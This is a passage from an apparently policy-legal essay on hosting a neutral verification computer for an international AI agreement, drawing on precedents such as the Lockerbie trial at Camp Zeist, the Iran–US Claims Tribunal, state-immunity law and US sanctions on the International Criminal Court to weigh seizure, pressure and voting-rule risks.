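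On 31 January 2001 the judges convicted Megrahi of murder and acquitted Fhimah. Five other Scottish judges heard Megrahi's appeal at Camp Zeist and rejected it, and he went to prison in Scotland.

Hans Köchler, an Austrian philosopher and one of the observers nominated by the UN, criticised the result within days. He argued that the two verdicts were inconsistent, since the prosecution had accused the men of acting together. He also objected that American government lawyers sat with the prosecution team in court and seemed to him to be influencing it. After the appeal, he called the outcome a spectacular miscarriage of justice.

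The first of these objections isn't very strong, because a court may find enough evidence against one defendant and too little against another. But doubts about the conviction also came from inside the Scottish system. In 2007 the Scottish Criminal Cases Review Commission, the public body that investigates possible wrongful convictions, referred the case back to the appeal court on six grounds. Most of them concerned Gauci's identification of Megrahi. A few days before picking Megrahi out at an identity parade, Gauci had seen a magazine photograph linking Megrahi to the bombing.

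No court ruled on those grounds at the time, because Megrahi, who had terminal cancer, abandoned the appeal in August 2009. The Scottish government released him on compassionate grounds a few days later. After he died in Tripoli in 2012, his family continued the case. The commission referred it again in 2020, and the appeal court upheld the conviction in January 2021. Robert Black, who had first suggested the neutral venue, became a persistent critic of the verdict.

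Libya accepted responsibility for its officials' actions in 2003 and agreed to pay the victims' families up to $2.7 billion, after which the Security Council permanently lifted the sanctions. The following year, Libya's prime minister said the country had paid to buy peace. So the trial helped end the diplomatic dispute without settling who had planted the bomb.

Another Lockerbie trial is due, this time in Washington rather than in a neutral country. American prosecutors have charged Abu Agila Mohammad Mas'ud Kheir Al-Marimi, a former Libyan intelligence official, with making the bomb. ABC News' *US judge eyes January trial date for Libyan man* (2026) reports that the judge postponed an August start so that defence lawyers could examine newly discovered evidence, and that jury selection may begin on 19 January 2027.

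### Would neutral judges have helped?

Moving the trial to the Netherlands met some of Libya's objections by making a transfer to the United States much harder and keeping the two men away from a Scottish jury that had been reading about the bombing for a decade. It did not address Mandela's complaint that the country bringing the case would also judge it. Black's original plan for an international panel would have gone further, and might have made the conviction harder to dismiss as one side's verdict.

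It might not have changed the argument about the evidence, though. Any judges would have had to decide how far to trust Gauci's memory, and would have depended on what governments chose to disclose. During the trial it emerged that prosecutors had seen fuller versions of CIA cables about an important witness than the defence had. The Scottish court had no power over the CIA, and judges from Sweden or Brazil would have had none either. The court therefore asked Scotland's chief prosecutor to seek better copies. The CIA released more of the text, and the defence used it to discredit the witness.

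A verification computer has two advantages over a trial. Commitments keep the Prover from replacing a damaging record, and a second machine can repeat a calculation, while nobody can repeat a witness's first impression. But commitments do not reveal work that the Prover never recorded. Putting the computer in a neutral country would not reveal it either, just as holding the Lockerbie trial at Camp Zeist did not help the court see the CIA's files.

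The hardware is the closer parallel to the Scottish judges. If the Verifier supplied all the chips and software for a centre in Switzerland, the Prover could reject an adverse result even if it accepted that the Swiss had behaved perfectly. The Lockerbie arrangement suggests that such a centre might be enough to start checking, particularly if both sides badly want an agreement, but its results would be a poor basis for sanctions.

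Everyone used the word "neutral" loosely. The Netherlands was a NATO ally of both Britain and the United States, and Camp Zeist had been an American base. Libya accepted the site anyway, apparently because it cared more about the promises about the two men than about the host's alliances.

### Nine judges in The Hague

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal came out of a worse crisis. In November 1979, Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and the United States froze Iran's assets. Meanwhile, American companies that had lost contracts and property in the Iranian revolution were suing in American courts. *The Iran-United States Claim Tribunal* puts the number of these claims at about 450, and courts had attached a substantial part of the frozen assets to secure them.

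Algeria acted as go-between. It consulted both governments and recorded their commitments in two declarations, which both governments accepted on 19 January 1981, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's website. Iran and the United States therefore did not have to sign a joint text. Iran would release the 52 hostages, and the United States would free the assets, cancel the attachments and end the lawsuits. The claims would go to a new tribunal.

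Iran and the United States each appoint three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six choose three more from other countries. If the six can't agree on a third-country member, either government can ask an outside "appointing authority" to choose. The secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration gave this role to the head of the Dutch supreme court, according to Selby and Stewart's *Practical Aspects of Arbitrating Claims Before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*. Most cases go by lot to one of three chambers, each with an Iranian, an American and a third-country member.

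Selby and Stewart, American officials working on the claims, thought the tribunal was unusual because states normally create such bodies after a conflict, when they are resuming relations. Iran and the United States had no plan to resume relations, but they agreed on the first three members from third countries within about three weeks.

The payment arrangements were just as important, because they spared successful claimants from having to find and seize Iranian property in other countries. Iran put $1 billion of its unfrozen assets into a security account to pay American claimants who won, and agreed to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. A subsidiary of the Dutch central bank held the money, and Algeria's central bank acted as escrow agent, the intermediary that controls payments. If the account had failed, the declarations would have allowed courts in any country to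 enforce an award under their own laws.

The two institutions differ in nearly everything except their host:

| | Camp Zeist | Iran–US tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Three Scottish judges | Three members from each side and three from other countries |
| Rules | Scottish criminal law and procedure | UN arbitration rules, adapted by the parties and the tribunal |
| Work | One trial and its appeal | Thousands of claims |
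| Who pays to run it | Britain | Both governments equally |
| What makes a decision effective | The court already holds the accused | An account already holds money for American claimants |
| Lifetime | 1999 to 2002 | 1981 to the present |

### An assault on a judge

The tribunal's members clashed despite the balanced appointments. Iran soon turned against Nils Mangård, the Swedish chairman of one chamber, and tried to disqualify him by its own decision. The dispute is recorded in the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Re Judge N. Mangård* (1982). Mangård stayed in his post because one party could not disqualify a member without going through the challenge procedure in the tribunal's rules.

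In 1983 an Iranian member of another chamber refused to sign several of its awards. In a statement on one of the cases, he accused the other two arbitrators, one of them a former head of France's highest court, of illegal acts, lies and hypocrisy, and said he was "condemned to work" with them (Shafeiei, 1983). The awards stood because they needed only two of the three votes.

On 3 September 1984, the same judge and another Iranian member, Mahmoud Kashani, physically attacked Mangård at the tribunal. The president suspended proceedings, and the United States formally challenged both attackers. Iran replaced them before the appointing authority ruled, and the tribunal resumed its work.

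The host had very little to do with this. Dutch police could protect the building from outsiders, but the attackers were entitled to be inside. A verification centre would face the same difficulty with the rivals' guards and engineers, who could do far more damage in a minute than two judges. The tribunal recovered because Iran could send new judges and reopen the files. If an engineer touched the chips during a scuffle at the centre, the operators would have to replace the chips as well as the staff involved. The centre would therefore need a rule for removing a rival's employee at once without giving that rival an excuse to stop the work.

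Challenges to judges continued for decades. Caplan's *Iran-US Claims Tribunal Reports* collects the papers from challenges decided in 2010, two brought by Iran and one by the United States. The outside appointing authority has also remained useful. Geneva Academy's *The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal Chooses Nicolas Michel* (2017) reports that this authority, a former president of the Dutch supreme court, appointed Michel, a Swiss law professor, to the tribunal. The members appointed by Iran and the United States then unanimously chose him as president.

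### Why neither side walked out

Iran probably stayed partly because its billion dollars was already in a Dutch bank and it had large claims of its own against the United States. The Americans stayed because their claimants were getting paid. By May 1984, according to Selby and Stewart, the tribunal had made 91 awards in favour of American claimants, worth $197 million. About $163 million of that came from settlements that the tribunal had recorded as awards. Iran evidently found it easier to settle when a panel might otherwise rule against it and the money was already out of its control.

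The money did not ensure Iran's full compliance. From late 1992 Iran let the security account stay below $500 million, and in 2000 the tribunal held that Iran was violating its obligation. By then most of the American claims had been resolved. Claimants eventually received more than $2.5 billion.

An AI agreement would need something comparable that both sides could lose. The closest proposal is Harack and colleagues' suggestion of keeping some of each state's AI chips on neutral territory, but chips lose value much faster than money. A deposit that loses half its value in a few years would have to be topped up regularly, and Iran's record suggests that a reluctant party would start to fall behind on the top-ups.

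### The cases that stalled

The tribunal has finished all the claims by private citizens and companies. The remaining cases are between the two governments, mostly over military equipment that Iran bought before the revolution, and they move extremely slowly. The tribunal heard the largest of them in 2019 and was still deliberating, according to a Times article republished by Mondaq in February 2026. In 2020 the tribunal ordered the United States to pay about $29 million and return some property, including a Stradivarius violin, but it is unclear how far the United States has complied. The security account cannot be used to pay this award because it covers only awards against Iran.

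The two governments have sometimes settled claims before the tribunal ruled on them. In 2016 the United States settled a claim over a trust account that Iran had used to buy American weapons. It returned $400 million and, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016), agreed to add $1.3 billion in interest. Because of sanctions, the United States made the first payment in cash. Iran released several American prisoners at almost the same time, and critics called the payment a ransom.

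War between Iran and the United States has not closed the tribunal. The latest conflict began on 28 February 2026, according to CNA's *Iran seeks US$290 billion in damages against the US* (2026). In May, Iran International's *Iran files case against US at Hague arbitration court* (2026) relayed an Iranian news agency's report that Iran had filed a complaint about American attacks on its nuclear facilities, sanctions and threats of force. *Case A-34*, an analysis by London barristers at Doughty Street Chambers, explains that Iran appears to rely on an American pledge in the 1981 declarations not to intervene in its internal affairs. Iran's 1996 case on the same pledge is still pending, so the barristers do not expect the tribunal to reach the new one soon.

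It is impressive that Iran still brings cases to a tribunal when its enemy, the United States, pays half the costs. But the tribunal may have survived partly because it is slow. It takes thirty years over the most sensitive questions, so neither government has an urgent reason to destroy it. A verification computer would have to produce results quickly, because one that delayed a finished AI model by even a few months would be useless. That speed would make it much more threatening than the tribunal.

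The Iran–US tribunal did best with a large number of similar, fairly technical claims, and worst with disputes about what the two governments had promised each other. Repeating a segment of a training run is closer to the technical claims. The centre could therefore report narrow facts, such as whether a segment matches its commitments, and leave diplomats or arbitrators to decide whether the Prover had broken the agreement. This would not remove the pressure on the computer, because a failed match would still be embarrassing, but it would keep arguments about the treaty out of the centre's work.

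### Majority or unanimity?

Each of the tribunal's chambers is rather like the three clusters in Cankaya's design, with one trusted by each rival and one by a third party. But two judges can make an award, whereas the clusters release a verdict only if all three agree. If the tribunal had required unanimity, an Iranian member could have blocked every award in his chamber by refusing to sign.

Unanimity is less urgent for computers than this comparison suggests, because honest clusters that repeat the same calculation should get the same answer. Judges can disagree in good faith, but if one cluster's answer differs from the other two, at least one of the machines must be faulty or dishonest. Outsiders can't immediately tell which. A Prover that expected to fail could therefore make its own cluster give a different answer, prevent the verdict and blame a broken chip.

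Majority voting would stop this, but the third party's cluster would decide the outcome whenever the rivals' machines gave different results. Both rivals would have a strong reason to corrupt it, and its owner would face the sort of pressure Mangård faced. Showing which cluster's result differed from the majority would also leak a little more information from the room.

A workable agreement might first require all three clusters to produce the same result. If they didn't, there would be a second run on replacement hardware within a fixed number of days. If one side's cluster again gave a different result, or that side refused to take part, the other two parties could issue the result. The rivals would also need to settle in advance who chooses the third party and who replaces it. The tribunal's appointing authority is a good model, since it is an outsider that fills the vacancy when the two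 sides can't agree.

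## Could a court, a creditor or the police seize the computer?

Voting rules for the three clusters would be of little use if an outsider could take the hardware away. A company to which one of the rivals owes money might ask a court to seize the chips and sell them. A criminal investigator might arrive with a search warrant. Or the host's government might order its own officials to take over the building. How well the law would hold them off depends largely on who owns the machines:

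| | Commercial company | One state | Two states jointly | International organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creditor with a judgment against one rival | Usually fails, but the company's own creditors can take the machines | Probably fails if the computer does only verification | Probably fails, and the other owner can object too | Fails unless the organisation consents |
| Investigator with a search warrant | Succeeds | Unsettled | Unsettled, and one owner might let the police in | Fails unless the organisation consents |
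| Host government acting by decree | Succeeds, probably with compensation | Probably unlawful, but hard to challenge | The same, with two offended powers | Breaks the host agreement, unless a security exception applies |

The table assumes that the organisation has a full headquarters agreement and that the other owners have no special treaty with the host. A treaty can give a state-owned computer roughly the protection shown in the last column, as Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia does for Estonia's data embassy.

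### A debt that has nothing to do with AI

If a state refuses to pay for goods or repay a loan, a creditor who wins in court may look for the state's property in any country. Most courts now give a foreign state immunity when it acts as a government, but not when it acts as a private business could, a distinction described in the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *State immunity*.

Giroud and Vallélian (2026), in *Quick Answers on State Immunity*, explain that Swiss courts let a creditor seize a state's property only if all of these conditions hold:

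1. The debt comes from something a private party could also have done, such as buying goods or taking out a loan.
2. The transaction behind the debt has a sufficient connection to Switzerland.
3. The state has not set the property aside for its public tasks.

A shipping company with a London judgment against one of the rival states for unpaid freight could not seize that state's AI chips in Geneva. The debt is commercial, but the freight had nothing to do with Switzerland, and keeping chips there does not create a connection. The result would be the same even if the state used the chips commercially, for example to mine cryptocurrency. The contractor that installed the centre's cooling would be better placed, because it did the work in Geneva. If the state didn't pay it, only the last condition would protect the chips.

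Relying on the connection rule would be unwise. Swiss judges invented it, scholars have heavily criticised it, and the Federal Supreme Court has begun to soften it. According to Giroud and Vallélian, a recent decision requires judges to consider why an arbitration took place in Switzerland. A supply contract that sends disputes to arbitrators in Geneva might therefore help the supplier seize the chips. The owners could agree to arbitrate elsewhere, but the computer's main protection is its purpose.

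### The 2004 Convention

The fullest written version of these rules is the United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2004. Its Articles 18 to 21 cover immunity from execution.

Before judgment, a creditor may ask a court to freeze property so that the debtor can't move it. Under Article 18, the court may freeze a state's property only if the state has expressly consented or has set that property aside to pay the claim.

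Article 19 applies after judgment. It keeps those two exceptions and adds another, for property that the state uses or intends to use "for other than government non-commercial purposes". This means a creditor can take property that serves a commercial purpose, such as a cargo of state-owned oil on its way to a buyer, but not property that serves a governmental one, such as the tax office's computers. The property must also be in the country where the court sits and have a connection with the body that the creditor sued, so a judgment against a state-owned shipping line would not normally reach chips belonging to the defence ministry.

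Article 20 confirms the usual rule that a state that consents to be sued has not consented to have its property seized. But a state can give that second consent in an ordinary written contract. If a rival's finance ministry signed a loan agreement with a sweeping waiver, a lender might argue that the waiver covers the verification chips. The host agreement should therefore say that no earlier waiver applies to the chips.

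Article 21 lists property that never counts as commercial:

- property that diplomatic missions use, or delegations to international organisations;
- military property;
- central bank property;
- archives and cultural heritage that are not for sale;
- objects of scientific, cultural or historical interest on exhibition and not for sale.

A verification computer is not on the list, but its stored commitments might qualify as state archives, and a machine belonging to a rival's delegation at a verification organisation could fall under the first category. The list is not exhaustive, so the owner could also rely on the general test in Article 19, since checking whether a rival has kept a treaty is plainly a governmental purpose.

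That argument would weaken if the centre rented out its idle chips to pay the electricity bill. It would be weaker still for the ambitious scheme in which rivals move ordinary AI work to neutral territory. Such a site might hold billions of dollars' worth of chips earning money from commercial models, and Article 19 lets creditors take that kind of property. The site would need much stronger treaty protection than a few racks used only for verification.

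The Convention is not yet in force. It needs 30 parties, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property* listed 25 in August 2026, including Switzerland and Austria. China and Russia have signed but not ratified it, and the United States has not signed. Once in force, it would bind a host state only towards other parties, so the United States and China could not invoke it as a treaty right unless they joined. Some of its rules may bind states anyway as customary law, which is unwritten law based on what states consistently do. Giroud and Vallélian report that Swiss courts have relied on the Convention as a statement of custom in several cases but left the question open in another.

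Countries have also joined the Convention on different terms. When the Netherlands acceded in April 2025, it reserved the right to let creditors freeze commercial property before judgment, and Norway reads the Convention as allowing this. A court taking that approach might have to decide early, perhaps on little evidence, whether a rack of chips is commercial property.

### Argentina's money in Basel

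An international organisation can protect a state's property even from creditors with a valid judgment. Two Cayman Islands investment funds, NML Capital and EM Limited, won judgments in New York ordering Argentina to pay them $284 million and $724 million plus interest. They then tried to seize money that Argentina and its central bank kept at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, an international organisation that serves as a bank for central banks.

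On 5 November 2009 a Basel judge granted two attachment orders totalling just over a billion Swiss francs, and the local debt office told the BIS not to release the assets. The BIS objected the next day, and the Swiss foreign ministry supported it. The following April, the debt office's supervisory authority declared both orders void. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court (2010) upheld that decision on 12 July.

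The judges relied on the BIS's 1987 headquarters agreement, under which nobody may seize deposits entrusted to the bank unless the bank has expressly agreed beforehand. The funds replied that Argentina was abusing this immunity by keeping its reserves in Basel to avoid paying its creditors. The judges declined to decide whether it was, reasoning that an international organisation would lose its independence if national courts could rule on which of its activities deserved protection. The organisation's own view prevails on that question, and if Switzerland disagrees, the two must negotiate or go to arbitration.

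The funds' remaining option was to ask the Swiss government to press the BIS, and they tried it. The Swiss Federal Council (2012) rejected their final appeal. It found nothing to suggest that the BIS, whose job includes accepting deposits from central banks, had used its immunity for anything other than its intended purpose.

A verification organisation would want the same clause for the weights and tests the rivals entrust to it. The protection might not hold if a rival used the building to hide unrelated assets, because the Swiss authorities may act against a real abuse of immunity.

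The organisation would also have to give its creditors a way to settle private disputes outside the Swiss courts. If it doesn't, Giroud and Vallélian explain, a claimant can in principle sue it in those courts despite its immunity. An arbitration clause in the cooling contract would therefore help protect the organisation's immunity as well as the contractor.

The attachment orders stood for more than five months before the supervisory authority struck them down. If debt officials entered to label or remove the machines, the owners would have to replace the chips even after winning on appeal. An order that only forbade moving the servers might be tolerable for a while, and a freeze on bank balances is easy to undo.

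The judgment also helps with this problem. A Swiss debt office normally has to carry out an attachment order without examining its merits, but it must refuse if the order is plainly void, as the order in the BIS case was. A clearer host agreement makes it easier for a local official to refuse an order before anyone reaches the server room.

### Fifty-four paintings in six trucks

In 2005 a creditor had Russian state property impounded in Switzerland for a few days. Noga, a Swiss trading company, said Russia owed it money from oil deals in the early 1990s. Swissinfo's *Government orders release of seized paintings* put the claim at more than $60 million, while The Moscow Times reported a figure of $895.7 million from Noga. Moscow's Pushkin Museum had lent 54 French paintings, including works by Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir, to an exhibition in the Swiss town of Martigny that summer and autumn.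 After the exhibition closed on 13 November, the authorities acted on an order from Geneva and impounded the paintings, which were reportedly already in six trucks.

Russian politicians were furious, and the speaker of the lower house said Switzerland had taken the works hostage. On 16 November the Swiss government ordered their release, using a constitutional clause that lets it override the cantons when national interests are at stake. RFE/RL (2005) reported that officials released all but nine that day. The other nine were in a customs vault that nobody could open until the next morning.

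Paul Seger, the foreign ministry's head of international law, told Swissinfo that international law protects a nation's cultural heritage from seizure by foreign courts. He added that the principle was now in a UN convention that should soon enter into force. He was referring to the 2004 Convention, which is still not in force 21 years later.

This was unusually quick for a court case, because the host's government wanted to avoid a dispute with a great power and had the authority to overrule local officials. A verification computer would probably get the same attention. But while a few days in custody did the paintings no harm, they would ruin the computer's chips.

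Noga had tried this before. In 2000 it had a Russian sailing ship, the Sedov, impounded in France for 11 days. The next year it froze the Russian embassy's bank accounts in Paris and tried to seize two fighter jets at the Paris Air Show, but they left before it could. French courts eventually sided with Russia over the ship and the accounts, and in 2003 a court ruled that the jets were military aircraft, which creditors could not take. A stubborn creditor can cause a lot of disruption even if it loses nearly every case.

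### When the other owner owes nothing

Joint ownership makes seizure harder for a creditor. Under Article 6 of the 2004 Convention, a lawsuit counts as being against a state if it seeks to affect that state's property, rights, interests or activities, even if the state is not a named party. If the shipping company has a judgment against one rival and tries to seize chips that both own, the other rival could claim its own immunity, since it would lose property over someone else's debt. The creditor might ask for only the debtor's half share, but selling that share would bring a new co-owner into the arrangement and affect the other rival almost as much. The other rival's immunity claim looks strong, although the Convention has no specific rule for property that two states own together.

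The rivals should own the chips directly or through an international organisation, rather than through a joint company. Giroud and Vallélian note that a state body with its own legal personality has immunity in Switzerland only when it acts with sovereign authority. To claim immunity, a joint company would have to prove that it was acting with that authority.

An American court protected shared infrastructure for a related reason in Weinstein v. Iran (2016). American victims of terrorist attacks and their families held large unpaid judgments against Iran. They tried to collect by seizing .ir, the ending that marks Iranian internet addresses, and served papers on ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system. A trial judge ruled that such a domain was not property that creditors could attach.

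The federal appeals court in Washington reached the same result for a different reason. It assumed that creditors could attach .ir, but refused to allow it, using its power under American law to protect people who had no part in the debt. If ICANN had to hand over a country's domain to creditors, the organisations that run other domains might stop trusting it and set up a rival system, which could split the internet.

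A rival could make much the same argument about a verification cluster, because seizing one side's chips would destroy a service the other side relied on. But depending on this argument would be risky. The judges were using their discretion under an American statute, and a court elsewhere might lack that power or care less about the side effects.

### Leased chips and hired operators

Few governments run their own large AI data centres, so the rivals might well lease chips from a cloud company or hire one to operate the site. Either arrangement would weaken the claim to immunity.

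Articles 18 and 19 protect the "property of a State". Leased chips belong to the leasing company, which could go bankrupt or pledge them to a bank. The state could argue under Article 6 that a seizure would affect its right to use them, but this is a harder argument than ownership. The leasing company might also have a contractual right to repossess the chips after a missed payment. An international organisation with a good headquarters agreement is better protected. The Global Fund's agreement with Switzerland, for example, covers property that the Fund merely uses.

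A private operator that works for a state does not thereby acquire the state's immunity. Under the Convention, an outside body counts as part of a state only to the extent that it is entitled to exercise the state's sovereign authority and is doing so. A firm that keeps the servers running for a monthly fee would probably not qualify. Its creditors could seize its own generators, cooling equipment and network switches, which would stop the computer as surely as seizing the chips.

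State property in private hands can still be immune from seizure. *Swiss Federal Supreme Court provides guidance on rules of State immunity* (Scherer and Giroud, 2011) describes a creditor's failed attempt to seize Kyrgyz state money held in Geneva by the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body. The money kept its immunity because Kyrgyzstan had earmarked it for monitoring its airspace. By the same reasoning, state-owned chips in a contractor's building should be immune, provided that the paperwork shows who owns each machine and what it is for.

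If a company owned everything, the shipping company from the earlier example would usually still fail to seize the computer, because a judgment against a state does not apply to its contractors. The shipping company could argue that the owner was really the state in disguise, a question the Convention leaves open. The owner's debts are a greater danger. An unpaid supplier could have the servers seized and sold in the ordinary way, and a bankruptcy administrator might see them mainly as an asset to sell.

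### A search warrant

The police might investigate a verification centre if an engineer stole model weights, a guard took a bribe, or somebody died in an electrical accident. If a commercial company owned the building, it would have to let them in. It could challenge the warrant in court, but often only after the search.

A state that owned the computer could not count on the 2004 Convention to prevent a police search. Switzerland declared on ratifying it that the Convention does not cover criminal proceedings, and Liechtenstein made the same declaration. The state would have to argue that customary law bars one government's police from searching another's official property. That is a respectable argument, but investigators may search anyway. French investigators searched 42 avenue Foch in Paris despite Equatorial Guinea's claim that the building was an embassy.

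A dispute between Timor-Leste and Australia is closer to the case of a hosted computer, because it concerned data. In December 2013 the two countries were in arbitration over an oil and gas treaty, and Timor-Leste alleged that Australia had bugged its cabinet offices during the negotiations. Australian intelligence officers searched the Canberra office of a lawyer advising Timor-Leste and took documents and electronic data. Australia's attorney-general had signed the warrant, so the state hosting the data was also the opposing party in the arbitration.

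Timor-Leste went to the International Court of Justice two weeks later. Australia promised to keep the material away from its lawyers in the arbitration, but said it might still use it for national security. The judges thought this left too great a risk. In March 2014 they ordered Australia to seal the material, ensure that nobody used its contents to Timor-Leste's disadvantage, and stop interfering with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. Australia returned the material in May 2015 and Timor-Leste dropped the case, so the judges never decided whether the seizure had been lawful.

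The order is encouraging because it protected a state's confidential data in a private office with no diplomatic status. But it came three months after the search. Sealing papers still helps at that point, because it can keep lawyers from reading what they haven't yet seen. A model's weights, however, can be copied in minutes, and nobody could be sure afterwards that no copy existed. The ICJ could hear the case only because both countries had accepted its general jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts it today, so they would need a clause in the host agreement giving a court or tribunal jurisdiction over such disputes.

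An organisation with inviolable premises could turn the police away, but it would be foolish to do so every time. The BIS's agreement requires it to cooperate with the Swiss authorities to prevent abuse of its immunities, and a verification centre would probably have a similar duty. If an engineer were killed, the centre could hand over camera footage and witness statements, and let investigators examine the body outside the server room.

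### A decree

A government can seize the computer without going to court, by issuing an order under emergency powers or asking parliament to pass a law. The 2004 Convention would offer little protection against this, because it deals with immunity from courts, and Articles 18 to 21 cover only measures connected with court proceedings.

If the host government seized the computer by decree, a company that owned it would be in the weakest position. Many countries let the government take private property in the public interest if it pays compensation, but money would not restore the rivals' trust in the chips or undo the leak of a secret. A state could protest that no government has authority over another's official property, and it might retaliate. Two states could protest and retaliate together, although one of them may have encouraged the host to seize the computer. An international organisation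 would have the clearest case, because the decree would break its headquarters agreement, unless that agreement had a general security exception like Switzerland's.

A promise of immunity would also be stronger in a treaty than in a domestic law. The families in the Weinstein case could pursue Iran's property because Congress had removed much of the immunity of countries that the American government lists as sponsors of terrorism. A host's parliament could likewise rewrite a domestic immunity law during a crisis. It could also pass a law that contradicted a treaty, but the treaty would still bind the host internationally, and the injured party could take the breach to arbitration.

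A federal government that can overrule a local court to protect foreign property, as in the case of the Pushkin paintings, can probably also overrule a local official who is trying to keep soldiers out of a verification centre. In a federal country, the host agreement should bind the regional authorities as well as the national government.

### Seizure by force

Immunity makes a seizure unlawful and gives the host more to lose, but cannot prevent one. Harack and colleagues point out that a host can always take the site by force, even if foreign guards control the building, as they do at many embassies. They conclude that every verification scheme has to plan for this, however unlikely it seems.

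If the host state seized the computer, other international organisations based there, such as those in Switzerland, would wonder whether it would honour its agreements with them. A government might accept that loss of trust if it believed that a model in the building threatened its survival, or if a great power threatened it with something worse.

Engineers can at least reduce what the host would gain from seizing the computer. Harack and colleagues mention mechanisms that stop hardware from working after a theft, and compare them to the locks on many nuclear weapons that prevent unauthorised use. The centre could also encrypt its stored data, keep the keys outside the country, and cut power to the chips if anyone broke in, which would clear the chips' working memory. Soldiers who got past the guards would then find expensive but fairly ordinary equipment.

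Harack and colleagues would let each side keep the right to wipe the machines, but a Prover that expected to fail a check could erase everything and claim that armed men had arrived. The commitments limit the damage, because the Verifier would still hold the fingerprints and could demand the same records again. A Prover that could not produce them would look guilty, so it would have gained only time. How much time would depend on whether another complete cluster was ready in a different country.

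## How could a host be pressed to interfere without seizing anything?

A government can stop a verification computer from working without seizing it. The centre needs engineers who can enter the country, suppliers willing to serve it, spare parts, and a host that can resist pressure. The host may sometimes have its own reasons to interfere, but in most of the precedents a great power pressured either the host or the companies that did the work. A host agreement offers little protection against pressure on those companies, because it binds only the host.

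### An engineer without a visa

On 26 November 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), who was due to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The PLO had observer status at the UN, and the UN's 1947 headquarters agreement forbids American authorities from obstructing the travel of anyone the UN invites. Secretary of State George Shultz said that Arafat condoned terrorism, and he based the refusal on a right to protect national security that Congress had reserved when it approved the agreement. The UN's legal counsel concluded that the United States had to grant the visa.

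The Assembly voted 151 to 2 to ask the United States to reconsider. When that failed, it voted to hold its debate on Palestine at the UN's offices in Geneva, where Arafat spoke on 13 December, 17 days after the refusal. In August 2025 the United States denied a visa to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and the Assembly let him speak by video the following month.

Neither solution would work well for a verification centre. The Assembly needed only a hall and interpreters, which the UN already had in Geneva. Moving AI chips would break the chain of custody that makes them trustworthy, so both rivals would have to inspect everything again. Some maintenance can be done remotely, but somebody has to be in the room to replace a failed chip.

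The host could disrupt the centre by delaying a visa without refusing it. For example, it could spend ten weeks processing a Chinese engineer's visa and explain that it was checking for links to espionage, which would be a reasonable check. If the rules require both sides to be present whenever anyone opens a rack, one missing engineer would halt those repairs for both sides. The centre could reduce this risk by keeping more staff in the country than it needs, on long residence permits, so that a delayed visa would take months to have any effect.

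### Suppliers that leave early

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague prosecutes genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Its agreement with the Netherlands makes its premises and archives inviolable. But the United States, which is not a member and objects to the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis, has hurt the court without entering its premises by imposing sanctions on its judges and prosecutors.

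On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an order that led to sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). American companies could no longer provide him with services. According to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, violators risk up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. In May, Quell (2025) reported in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that his British bank accounts were blocked. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

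More than a year after the official's email was cut off, outsiders still could not say for certain who had done it, even after a parliament had asked questions. Microsoft said that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process leading to the official's "disconnection", and that it never suspended its services to the ICC itself. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial, and Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported the company's account that it had suspended the address in consultation with the court. In February 2026 a Microsoft vice-president, Hugh Milward, told a British parliamentary committee that the decision had been the court's and not Microsoft's. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company later apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked for a correction. An unexplained failure at a verification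 centre could be harder to trace than the loss of one email account.

By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court. The court began replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, a German open-source package. In September 2026 it decided to give up every IT system whose owner is under American jurisdiction, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026).

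Buying from European suppliers did not solve the problem. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch company that supplied the court with cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts that same month. The United States had not yet sanctioned the court as an institution. It did so on 9 October, when it cut the court off from American banks and technology companies and from the dollar, and gave American businesses six months to wind up their dealings with the court, as Quell (2026) reported in *‘Piece by piece’*.

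US sanctions on the International Criminal Court take effect on 7 April 2027 and will punish companies and individuals who provide services to it, according to van den Berg (2026), in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*. The Dutch government has discussed using the EU's blocking statute, a law that can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option". MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the court's judges are suing the US government over the sanctions on them personally.

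A verification centre would be better placed than the ICC in one respect, because the United States would rely on it for evidence about China and so would want it to work. The danger would come when the centre was about to report something embarrassing about an American developer, or after an American government had lost interest in the agreement. Benjamin Thorne, a scholar interviewed by Anderson (2026) in *US sanctions*, thinks Washington may see the ICC as an "institutional pilot". If so, other institutions should expect similar treatment.

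The centre would also have far fewer suppliers than a court with hundreds of staff. It could own its software outright, hold its money in several currencies and pay contractors in advance. But it would still need a bank, an electricity company and somebody to repair the cooling, and any of them might leave before the law required it, as ProcoliX did.

### An operator with two governments over it

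SWIFT, a cooperative owned by banks, carries the messages that banks send each other about payments. It is based near Brussels and operates under Belgian law. In 2001 it kept copies of its messages at two centres, in the Netherlands and Virginia. After the attacks of 11 September, the US Treasury served orders on the Virginia centre for data that might help trace terrorists' money. The central banks that oversee SWIFT knew about the orders. Most of the banks whose messages were involved learned of them from the New York Times in June 2006, nearly five years after they began.

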